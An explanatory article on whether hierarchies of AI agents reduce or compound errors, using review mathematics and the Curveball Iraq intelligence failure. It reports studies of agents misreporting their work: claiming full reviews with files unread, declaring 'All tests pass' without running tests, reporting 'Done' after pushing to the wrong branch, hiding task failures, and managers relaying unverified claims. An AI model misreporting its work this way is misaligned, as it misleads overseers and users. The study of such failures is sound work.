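# Whether hierarchies of AI agents reduce or compound errors compared with human organizations

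## What an agent hierarchy is and what the comparison asks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and acting on the results. Companies and researchers now often run many agents together and give them office roles. A worker agent does a task and reports the result. A manager agent assigns work to other agents, reviews their reports or passes a summary upward. An agent hierarchy is an arrangement with at least one manager agent between the workers and the final decision. In a flat team, agents share work or comments, and none can reject another's output.

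Human organizations use layers of review partly to catch mistakes. Layers can also make mistakes harder to catch, because a claim with three signatures looks safer than a claim with one, even if none of the signers checked it. The question is which effect is stronger in a hierarchy of language models, and whether the balance is better or worse than in human organizations.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a typical hierarchy, which the AI company built for its Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent then decides whether to send them out again. A separate agent matches the claims in the final report to places in the sources. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes a similar hierarchy for programming. An expensive model reads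 the description of a bug, writes a plan and reviews the repair, while a cheaper model with full access to the code explores the files and makes the changes. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, the manager splits up the task, coordinates the workers and handles failures, and it both combines the results and checks their quality.

### An unchecked claim on its way up

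Suppose a manufacturer uses agents to track its orders. A worker agent has to find out whether a shipment of valves will arrive on Friday. It opens the order page, sees Friday listed as the expected date, and reports that "the supplier confirmed delivery" without having contacted the supplier. A manager agent reads the report, finds that it answers the question, and approves it. A second manager agent condenses twenty approved reports into a summary and writes that all of the week's deliveries are confirmed. A scheduling agent then reads the summary in a shared record and books a crew for Friday.

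The first manager had the best chance to catch the error. The worker's log, which lists every action it took, contains no message to or from the supplier, so anyone who compared the report with the log would have seen the gap. The manager could also have made a grounded check, meaning one against something outside the agents' own text, by searching the company mailbox or calling the supplier. The second manager had only twenty approved reports and no logs, but it could still have asked what each confirmation was based on. The record that reached the scheduling agent included the word "confirmed" but no mention of the order page. If that agent had asked the second manager whether the date was firm, the second manager would have answered from the same report.

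The claim gained standing at each of these steps although nobody added new evidence, which is known as claim laundering. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) formalizes this idea. It defines the warrant for a claim as the observations that ground it and the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule. Laundering happens when a claim enters a step with weak warrant and the system then treats its warrant as strong, even though the step added neither. In one of the paper's examples, an "analyst" agent makes a claim, a "validator" agent replies that the analysis is correct, and the system files the reply as evidence and marks the claim "validated". The paper proposes labeling sources by type, so that a database query or a sensor reading can count as an observation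 but a language model's output never can.

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that better models cannot fix the problem. This is true of faults that a manager cannot detect from the report, however capable the manager is, but not of review in general. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are faulty, and a reviewer rejects 12 of the faulty ones and 4 of the sound ones. Of the 84 reports that pass, 8 are faulty, so the share of faulty reports has fallen from 20% to under 10% although the reviewer made no new observation. But this requires the reviewer to be able to tell faulty reports from sound ones. A true "the supplier confirmed delivery" and a false one consist of the same words, so a manager that reads only the report will approve both equally often, and its approval carries no information about whether the report is true.

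Doubt can also disappear before any manager sees the claim. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a handoff between agents usually transmits a decision but not how close it was. If the worker wavered between "expected" and "confirmed" and the handoff form has room for only one word, the next agent cannot tell a near-tie from a firm finding. In their experiments, adding an uncertainty signal to the handoff reduced overconfidence in every receiving model they tested.

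Real worker agents do file reports like the invented one. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to review sets of files, then compared the final reports with the logs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The researchers designed the scenarios to make thorough review difficult because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in everyday work. A second experiment, with six Claude and GPT models, is more relevant to hierarchies. Agents that had to delegate to subagents covered more files but were no more honest about the ones they missed. When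 their reviews were incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Individual cases show how such a report can get past a manager. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent declared "All tests pass" after twelve actions, none of which ran a test. A manager that checked the log would see that the claim was false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case that is harder to catch. The agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to a different branch from the one under review. A manager that asked for evidence of passing tests would have received it, even though the work had not been delivered.

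There is less evidence about what managers do with such reports. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) mentions internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that the model, when it directs other agents, can relay their claims to users without verifying them. The card gives no rate, and Anthropic left the analysis of multi-agent settings for later.

### Errors of review and the baselines

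A manager makes a false approval when it accepts a faulty report and a false rejection when it sends back a sound one. Its detection rate is the share of faulty reports it rejects. This rate means little without the false rejection rate, since a manager that rejects every report detects every fault. False rejections waste time and money, and they can introduce errors if a worker responds by changing a correct answer.

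Two group failures can affect both rates. In an information cascade, people or agents follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information. In the supplier case, this would happen if the second manager had an email about a factory delay but disregarded it because the first manager had approved the report. In groupthink, members of a cohesive group suppress doubts in order to agree. Whether the term fits agents is disputed. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that motivation, identity and trust cannot be assumed in agent collectives. In people, the wish to belong drives much of groupthink. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, count groupthink among the human management concepts that apply to agents, and observe that collaborating agents tend to settle too early on the same ideas. Agents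 may show the same outward pattern as people even if the cause differs.

Studies compare hierarchies with a single agent, a flat team or a human organization. The single agent is the most common baseline, and it shows whether the extra agents are worth having. But a hierarchy's gain over a single agent may have nothing to do with review. In Anthropic's internal tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic attributes the success of such teams mainly to the amount of text they process, which is about 15 times as much as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent.

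*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* examines the manager's contribution on 200 software bugs. A strong manager with a weak worker solved 62%, compared with 60% for the strong model alone. A weak manager with a weak worker solved 42%, compared with 44% for the weak agent alone. These two-point gaps could easily be chance. The 20-point gap between the strong and weak managers is much less likely to be, and it suggests that adding a manager helps little unless the manager is good.

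The result of a comparison also depends on what the study counts as success. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents to single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams did better on business goals but worse on the ethical rules the models are supposed to follow, partly because agents that kept to the rules failed to correct those that did not. If the study had measured only business results, the teams would simply have appeared more successful.

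A flat team is the better baseline for isolating the effect of authority. *OrgAgent* (2026) summarizes management research that associates flat organizations with flexibility and hierarchical ones with stronger supervision. Most comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams change several things at once, including who talks to whom and how much. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) changes a single link. The manager may only comment on the work in the flat version, while the worker must follow the manager's directive in the hierarchical version.

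A human organization is the most important baseline for the comparison with people, and the hardest to build. *CoworkerBench*, a November 2026 test of agents as office colleagues, illustrates the difficulty. Professionals took the agent's place for 186 simulated workdays, 126 of them with an AI assistant. They did not know the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, so the comparison favors the agents. The test also compares individuals rather than organizations. To compare an agent hierarchy with a human one, researchers mostly have to rely on separate evidence, such as official inquiries and field studies for humans and experiments with models for agents.

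### How agents differ from employees

Findings about human organizations apply to agents only as far as the two are alike. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue for borrowing from organization science, within limits. In a firm, contracts and the balance of risk and reward shape what people do, and directors oversee them. In an agent system, a reward function replaces the contract, and the platform's creators replace the directors. Agents also lack the bodies and life experience that shaped human social behavior. An agent system therefore cannot simply copy a firm's structure, and its organizational principles have to be "machine-compatible". Under the paper's test, a system that follows a principle should be expected to perform better over a set of tasks than the same system under a baseline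 principle.

Xian and colleagues take some of their proposals from high-reliability organizations, which work in dangerous conditions and rarely have accidents. One rule in these organizations is a reluctance to simplify. Xian and colleagues apply it to coding agents by requiring them to execute an operation before committing the change, which is a grounded check. They also propose that specialized agents, such as safety guards and compliance officers, critique the workers. The supplier example suggests that executing the code is more valuable, because it provides outside evidence, while a compliance agent that reads the same report as everyone else only adds another reading of it. Theirs is a position paper, and they test neither proposal.

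Several differences affect review, most obviously that many agents may be copies of one model. Two employees who check the same order bring different training and habits to it. Agents built on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes, as Lattimer and colleagues note, so a team of them has less independent judgment than a team of people. Researchers have measured these correlated errors. For a hierarchy, the question is how often a second manager on the same model would catch a fault that the first missed.

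Employees are known to hide bad news from their superiors to look good or avoid punishment. Agents have no careers to protect, but in tests they also often fail to report problems. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models tasks that broken tools or missing files made impossible. When the agents could not open the file they needed, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate of any model, and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. These models date from 2025, but the 2026 results on unread files are consistent with the finding. One explanation, which Smyth and colleagues suggest but have not tested, is that training rewards the appearance of a finished task. If so, training gives agents a different reason to hide failure. Agents may also have less reason to be careful. A human manager who signs off on a false delivery date may have to answer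 for it, and it is unclear what, if anything, holds a manager agent accountable in the same way.

Managers in agent hierarchies usually see only text. A human purchasing manager can talk to a colleague in person, hear hesitation in their voice, and learn over the years who says "confirmed" when they mean "probably". Agents often fail to carry what they learn from one task to the next, even with a memory system, according to Lattimer and colleagues. But an agent's log can contain every action it took, and hardly any human supervisor has such a record of a subordinate's day. The log can help only if the manager receives it and reads it.

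Agents tend to agree with what they are told, even when it is wrong. This should weaken review, since a manager may accept a confident but mistaken report, and a worker may abandon a correct answer because a manager objected. The tendency varies between models, and newer models do not always show less of it. Anthropic found that when a user pressed a false claim that contradicted the model's own knowledge, Claude Opus 5 gave in more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but less often than the company's other recent models.

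Finally, developers can return an agent to an earlier point and run it again, or split it into several copies that try different approaches, which no employer can do with staff. Anthropic uses saved checkpoints to resume work after a failure. A manager could also use them to review work, by rerunning the supplier query from the start and comparing the answers. This would expose a slip that occurs in one run out of ten. But if the model habitually reads an expected date as a confirmation, all ten runs will make the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it.

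## Mathematical models of review in layers

Adding reviewers has the same weakness as rerunning a task, and a little arithmetic shows how much it matters.

### Independent layers and shared blind spots

Suppose a share e of all reports is faulty, and each manager in a chain catches a share d of the faulty reports that reach it. After k managers, the faulty reports that remain make up e(1 − d)^k of the original total. If 100 of 1,000 reports are faulty and each manager catches 70% of the faulty reports it receives, the first manager leaves 30 faulty reports, the second 9 and the third about 3, or 0.27% of the original thousand.

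This works only if a fault that slipped past the first manager is as easy for the second to catch as any other fault. The false supplier confirmation was different, since no manager could have caught it from the report alone. Let b be the share of faults that none of the managers can see, and let d now stand for the detection rate on the others. The surviving share becomes

e[b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^k]

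If b is 30%, then 30 of the 100 faulty reports get past every manager, and three layers of review reduce the other 70 to 21, then 6, then 2. About 32 faulty reports remain, which is 3.2% of the thousand and nearly twelve times as many as before. Adding more managers cannot bring the share below 3%.

A single manager that can see every fault and catches 70% of them also leaves an error rate of 3%. So if reading the worker's log removes the blind spot, one manager with the log does about as well as an endless chain of managers without it.

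A shared blind spot also makes the detection rate fall from one manager to the next. In this example the first manager catches 49% of the faulty reports it receives, the second 29% and the third 12%. The managers are equally good, but each receives a higher share of faults that none of them can detect than the one before. A company could look for this pattern by planting known faults and recording which manager catches each one.

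Every layer also rejects some sound reports. If each manager wrongly rejects 10% of the sound reports it sees, 656 of the 900 get through three layers without a rejection. The third manager alone rejects 73 sound reports, while catching about 6 faulty ones if the layers are independent and about 4 if they share the blind spot.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, applies similar reasoning to a hub, a manager that combines the output of n workers into one result. Each worker errs independently with probability p, and any uncaught error makes the result fail. Without review, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. A hub that catches each error with probability d lowers this upper bound to np(1 − d). In Banu's example, three coding agents each err 10% of the time, so their combined release is faulty 27.1% of the time. A reviewer that catches half of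 the errors lowers this to 14.3%.

Banu calls this error amplification, by a factor of at most n without the hub and n(1 − d) with it. The factor depends on the baseline, however, which Banu takes to be the failure rate p of a single agent writing only one of the three parts. An agent that wrote all three parts with the same error rate per part would also fail 27.1% of the time, so the reviewed team would be the better choice. Banu also cites published measurements of the factor, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. The factor is higher for independent agents, as predicted, but Banu warns against reading these measurements as estimates of n or d, because they average over very different tasks and designs.

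Workers that run on the same model probably break the assumption of independent errors. This is harmless in one respect, because errors that cluster in the same runs leave more of the other runs free of errors. But Banu expects the hub to find errors partly by comparing the workers' outputs, and workers that make the same mistake will agree.

### One approval or several

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines the trade-off between rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. It compares two ways of organizing people who sometimes make both errors. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In what the paper calls a polyarchy, it goes ahead as soon as any one reviewer approves it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, in which all members review the project and a minimum number must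 approve it.

Suppose two reviewers decide independently, and each approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If both must approve, a good project passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If either approval is enough, a project fails only when both reviewers reject it, so a good project passes with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

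| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy: both of two must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy: either of two is enough | 96% | 51% |
| Committee: two of three must approve | 90% | 22% |

The hierarchy and the polyarchy each reduce one kind of error but increase the other. The committee of three does better than a single reviewer on both, but it always needs three reviews. The hierarchy needs on average 1.8 reviews for a good project and 1.3 for a bad one, since the second level reviews only what the first approved. Sah and Stiglitz note that if reviews cost almost nothing, a committee never does worse than a hierarchy of the same size, because it can require unanimity.

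The best number of levels depends on the stakes. Before review costs, the value of an n-level hierarchy is proportional to 0.8^n − β × 0.3^n, where β is the total potential loss from bad projects divided by the total potential gain from good ones. If β is 1, two levels are best. If bad projects are as common as good ones but approving one costs ten times what a good one earns, β is 10 and four levels are best. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, in general, better projects or costlier reviews call for fewer levels. By the same logic, a company whose worker agents are mostly right, and whose mistakes cost little to undo, should have few levels of managers.

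This result depends on Sah and Stiglitz's assumption that a rejection is final. A manager agent usually sends a rejected report back, and the worker submits it again. If the worker changes nothing of substance and the manager's verdict varies at random between readings, three attempts raise a bad report's chance of passing a single manager from 30% to 1 − 0.7^3, or 66%. This is the formula for a polyarchy with three reviewers, even though the agents are arranged in a hierarchy.

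Sah and Stiglitz also assume that all reviewers are equally able, and copies of one model fit that assumption better than any human staff could. But their calculation assumes independent errors too, which are less likely when the reviewers are copies. Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers pass on only a yes or a no because people cannot share everything they know, whereas agents can at least forward the whole file.

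The models also assume that each reviewer's error rates stay the same however many levels there are, and it is unclear whether this is true even of people. Reitzig and Maciejovsky describe two opposite predictions about middle managers. Information economists expect them to pass more suggestions upward in a taller hierarchy, so that the firm does not miss good ones. Organizational psychologists expect them to pass fewer, because managers fear being judged and feel they have little control. An agent might likewise become stricter or more lenient if it is told in its instructions that other reviewers will follow.

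### What correlated reviewers are worth

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, explains the committee's advantage. If each voter is right more than half of the time and the voters err independently, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. With voters who are right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. If each voter is right less than half of the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, so a large panel of models is wrong more often than a small one on the kinds of report that most models misread.

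Correlated errors shrink the panel. Suppose n reviewers each score a report, their errors all have variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The average of the n errors then has variance v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. For m independent reviewers it would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Nine reviewers with an average correlation of r = 0.1 are worth five independent ones, and with r = 0.5 they are worth 1.8. As the number of reviewers grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/r. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine models that included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that correlation, the nine are worth 2.18 independent votes, and a larger panel with the same average correlation would be worth at most about 2.6.

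This formula applies when someone averages the reviewers' judgments. A chain instead depends on how often the second manager catches a fault that the first one missed. If both have detection rate d and their misses have correlation r, this probability is d(1 − r), which falls to zero when r is 1. With a miss rate of m = 1 − d, both managers miss a fault with probability m^2 + rm(1 − m). Dividing by m gives the probability that the second misses a fault the first has missed, m + r(1 − m), so the second catches it with probability (1 − m)(1 − r). For d = 0.7 and r = 0.4, the second manager catches 42% of the faults the first missed, and the two together let through 17% of all faults. If their misses were uncorrelated, these figures would be 70% and 9%.

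The blind-spot model is a special case. If the managers cannot see 30% of the faults and catch 70% of the rest, their misses have a correlation (r) of 0.41. Both calculations describe the same weakness, but the blind-spot version is more useful to a designer because it shows where to look for a remedy. Using a different model as the second manager lowers r if the two models tend to miss different faults, but it does not help with faults that no reader of the report could see.

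### When reviewers follow each other's decisions

Reviewers with independent evidence can still make the same mistake if each sees what the others decided. The standard model comes from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. People decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal, a piece of evidence that is right with probability p, and sees all earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. Anyone whose information is evenly balanced flips a coin.

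Let p be 0.7, and suppose the thing is in fact good. The first person follows their signal and adopts with probability 0.7. The second can work out the first person's signal from that decision. If the second person's own signal agrees with it, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and they flip a coin. The first two people therefore

- both adopt with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595,
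- both reject with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195,
- split with probability 0.21.

Suppose a third person has seen two adoptions but has a bad signal. The two adoptions favor "good" by odds of 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1, and the bad signal favors "bad" by 7 to 3. Together they leave a 57% chance that the thing is good, so the third person adopts despite the signal. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted either way, and so learns nothing from that adoption. This puts the fourth person, and everyone after, in the same position as the third, which is called an information cascade.

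If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person decides as if first in line. Each new pair has the same chances, so the share of sequences that settle on the wrong choice is 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or 24.7%. For any p, this share is (1 − p)(2 − p)/[2(1 − p + p^2)].

An endless line of careful people thus gets the answer right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for one person alone and 78% for a majority of three who vote without seeing each other's choices. Approvals inside a cascade are also easy to overrate. After twenty adoptions in a row, the odds that the adopted option is good are still about 3 to 1, but an observer who took the twenty decisions for independent judgments would put them at more than twenty million to one.

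Bikhchandani and his coauthors use the example of a referee who learns that other journals have already rejected a paper. Only rejections can cascade there, because an acceptance ends the process. In a chain of managers, a rejection stops the report, so only approvals can cascade. Suppose half of the reports are faulty and each manager has their own evidence, which is right 70% of the time. If the managers use only their own evidence, 9% of the faulty reports pass two levels and 2.7% pass three. If each also takes the earlier approvals into account, as in the model, 19.5% pass two levels and no later level stops any of them.

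This happens even though every manager behaves sensibly given what it knows, because the managers pass on their decisions but not their evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this research, contrasts this with the case in which people can see each other's signals. The shared evidence then keeps growing, and the group eventually settles on the right choice. One of the review's real-world examples is a study of kidney transplants, in which patients refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

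Cascades are also fragile, because the people in them are never very sure. In the example, anyone with evidence more than 75.3% reliable should follow it, even if it contradicts any number of earlier adoptions. A single reliable grounded check can therefore overturn many earlier approvals, if the agent making it trusts the result more than those approvals.

Agent hierarchies can do worse or better than the model predicts. A second manager that reads the same report as the first often has no private signal, so its approval adds no information even before a cascade begins. The model also assumes that decision makers weigh evidence correctly, whereas agents tend to agree with what they are told. If an agent defers to a single predecessor, the cascade starts one step earlier, and the whole chain is only as accurate as its first member. But a system can give each manager the evidence along with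 the earlier decisions, or hide those decisions until every manager has reached its own.

### What gets lost on the way up

The models so far assume that a report passes through the hierarchy unchanged, but in practice managers also summarize. The economist Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, compared messages in a bureaucracy to a whispering game. According to an essay on Econlib, he expected error to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message.

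A small calculation illustrates both effects. If each handoff preserves a given detail with probability 0.95, the detail survives four handoffs 81% of the time. A message made up of five such details arrives complete only 36% of the time. (Strictly speaking, it is the chance of an intact message that falls exponentially.)

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) argued that officials distort what they tell their superiors out of self-interest, and that under common conditions these distortions accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out. Leaders at the top then receive a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. This is worse than random error. If each of four levels errs by 5% at random, up or down, a forecast typically arrives about 10% off, and averaging many forecasts removes most of the error. If each level instead inflates the forecast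 by 5%, every forecast arrives 22% too high, and averaging doesn't help.

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) applied the same kind of multiplication to control passing down through the levels of a firm. If each level achieves 90% of what the level above intended, four levels achieve 66%. A firm that adds levels can employ more people but gets less out of each, so beyond some size, growth is no longer profitable. Williamson held the quality of communication between levels fixed. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) let it change over time and use a simulation to argue that every hierarchy eventually loses control of itself permanently.

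Both Downs and Tullock proposed ways to check the official channel. Downs thought that duplicate channels and ways around the middle levels look wasteful but are necessary, because people at the top have no other way to measure the distortion. Tullock favored reviewing subordinates' work at random and without warning. In the supplier example, the second manager could open the logs behind 3 of its 20 approved reports. If 4 of the 20 were faulty, it would have a 51% chance of picking at least one. Weekly checks would soon reveal that something was wrong.

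Agents do not fit Downs's premise, since they have no promotions to seek, but his conclusion may still hold for them. The worker agents that claimed to have read files they had never opened all erred in their own favor, and errors in the same direction add up. But agents can bypass the middle levels more easily than officials can. According to another Econlib essay, misunderstandings are hard to clear up in a bureaucracy because the decision maker does not talk to the experts directly. A manager agent can attach the worker's original report and log to its summary with almost no effort, although someone still has to read them.

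Banu also has a theorem that when one agent hands a task to another, the receiver can have no more information than the sender had about the result so far, and has less whenever the handoff omits something relevant. In Banu's example, a bug fix takes three steps of 100 tokens (units of text) each. A single agent uses 300 tokens, while three specialists use 390, because each of the two handoffs takes 25 tokens for the message and 20 to reconstruct what the message left out. Splitting the work is worthwhile only if one of the specialists can see or do something that the single agent could not.

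### A limit on agents that exchange only text

Banu's result about handoffs rests on the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, uses it to set a limit on whole conversations between agents. Let E be the evidence, such as the supplier's order page, and let O^t be everything the agents write in round t. The mutual information I(E; O^t) measures in bits how much a reader of O^t can learn about E. If the agents in the next round work only from O^t, then on average

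I(E; O^(t+1)) ≤ I(E; O^t)

Further discussion can preserve or lose the information that the first answers gave about the evidence, but it cannot add to it. Suppose a report is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a reviewer's verdict is right 70% of the time. The verdict carries 0.12 bits of information about the report. If the next agent reverses the verdict one time in ten when passing it on, its message carries only 0.08 bits, and later agents that read only this message cannot recover the rest.

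Shin lists four conditions for the theorem: the agents share the same model parameters, they see the evidence only once at the start, each round depends only on the round before, and the system combines outputs symmetrically. The loss is strict when the combining step throws away distinctions, as votes and summaries do. A result with K possible values can carry at most log2 K bits, so an approval or rejection carries at most one bit, however long the log behind it. In the supplier example, the second manager received twenty approvals and no logs or reports, so it would have had at most twenty bits of information about a week of work.

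The conditions are stricter than necessary, because the inequality holds without identical models or symmetry as long as no new information about the evidence enters after the first round. Shin accepts this for mixed teams, where combining, say, GPT-4 and Claude changes how fast the information erodes but cannot raise it above its starting level. The same limit therefore applies to a chain of managers running on different models if they see only each other's text.

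Shin also applies the theorem to single models that reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, and argues that longer reasoning means more loss. This argument is less convincing because the evidence normally stays in the model's context while it reasons. Each new step can draw on the original evidence, so the condition that it appears only once does not hold.

The limit applies to information about the evidence, not to accuracy. A reviewer that rejects reports with impossible figures makes the remaining ones more reliable, although it adds no information about the evidence. In one debate format in Shin's experiments, the agents kept 88% of their baseline accuracy on scientific claims, but a score for how well the evidence supported their reasoning fell by 43%. With majority voting, the score fell to 1.7% of the baseline, though this drop is less dramatic than it looks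 because a bare vote contains hardly any reasoning to score.

A companion theorem covers agents that go back to the evidence, E. If each round keeps the earlier text and adds something an agent wrote with direct access to E, the text's information about E cannot fall, and it can rise until the text contains everything in E. Agents with tools can meet this condition by opening a log or running a test. The first theorem still applies to a manager that only condenses approved reports. E is also limited, since the order page could show the manager that Friday was only an expected date, but not whether the valves would arrive then.

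## The official inquiries into Curveball and the Iraq weapons estimate

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and could make them in mobile plants. After the invasion, investigators found neither. Nearly all the agencies' information about the plants came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. He was lying, and the agencies had never questioned him.

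Two official inquiries reconstructed how Curveball's story reached the top of the US government. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the agencies' judgments with the reports behind them. The *Case Study* (March 2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, traces the warnings about Curveball through the CIA. The two reports show what most of the people in the chain knew when they passed the claim on.

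### From Germany to the CIA

Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, left Iraq in 1999 and went to Germany, where he sought asylum. He told German intelligence officers that he was an engineer who had worked on biological weapons plants mounted on trucks and rail cars. He said that there were seven of these plants, that one had begun production in 1997, and that an accident at one in 1998 had killed 12 workers.

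The Germans would not let American officers question Curveball, and said that he refused to speak to Americans. They sent reports on their interviews to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that collects information from human sources. Curveball spoke English and Arabic, the Germans worked in German, and Defense HUMINT translated the reports back into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent almost 100 of them to other agencies.

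Defense HUMINT never tried to find out whether Curveball was truthful. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit", and that a source counted as validated if the analysts found the information credible. But analysts can judge from a report only whether it is consistent and technically plausible, not whether the source was where he claimed to be or what he hoped to gain. The manager who read that "the supplier confirmed delivery" had the same problem, with no log to compare the statement with.

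Analysts at the CIA's weapons center examined the story in early 2000 and found it detailed, technically sound and consistent with earlier intelligence. It also fitted what they expected, because specialists believed countries were generally moving from large fixed plants to small mobile ones. A State Department analyst later told the Senate committee that this was "like a built-in bias".

The first doubts arose in May 2000, when a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA met Curveball for a medical test to see whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The test was inconclusive, but the employee noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. No other American intelligence official met Curveball before the war. In early 2001, the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him.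 CIA operations officers shared this with the CIA's analysts but not with those at other agencies.

The best chance to expose Curveball came in 2001, when two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of one of his sites showed a wall across the path that the trailers supposedly used. The analysts set this physical evidence aside because the rest of his story was plausible, and suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. They continued to trust him even after April 2002, when another foreign service that received his reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

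### How the wording hardened

While these doubts accumulated, the agencies' statements became more certain.

| Date | Statement | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2000 | Joint assessment by the agencies | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons center paper | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents |
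| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet to Senate committees | "we know" that Iraq can produce agents in mobile units |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" mobile plants, according to multiple sources |

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgment of all the US intelligence agencies. The "multiple sources" were Curveball, who supplied about a hundred reports, and three other people. According to the WMD Commission, each of the three supplied one report on mobile facilities. One was an asylum seeker who took back his statement in October 2003. Another came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein, and described research laboratories rather than production plants. The third described fermentation units on trucks and rail cars.

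The physical evidence was no stronger. Satellite images showed the sites Curveball had described, but no mobile plants. US contractors confirmed that his design would work, and United Nations inspectors had found Iraqi documents from the 1990s that discussed mobile fermentation. All of this fit his story, but it would fit equally well if he were an engineer who knew the sites and had invented the plants. A CIA officer made much the same objection in December 2002, arguing that the matches showed only that he had been to the sites.

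The source from the Iraqi National Congress should not have been used. The DIA officer who interviewed him in early 2002 thought that someone had coached him, but the agency's report called him reliable. In May 2002, Defense HUMINT issued a notice that he was a fabricator but did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember that the report was worthless. By July his information was in use again, and it went into both the October estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on the speech without realizing that it relied on this source.

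The agencies also had no system for tracing which finished papers relied on which source. A team of AI agents could have the same problem if it deleted a worker's false report but kept the summaries that other agents had based on it.

The estimate took less than three weeks, from September 12 to October 1. To save time, the drafters began with text from earlier papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the council in charge of the estimate told the Senate committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". The drafters called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his reports were technically plausible, but the WMD Commission notes that other readers would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

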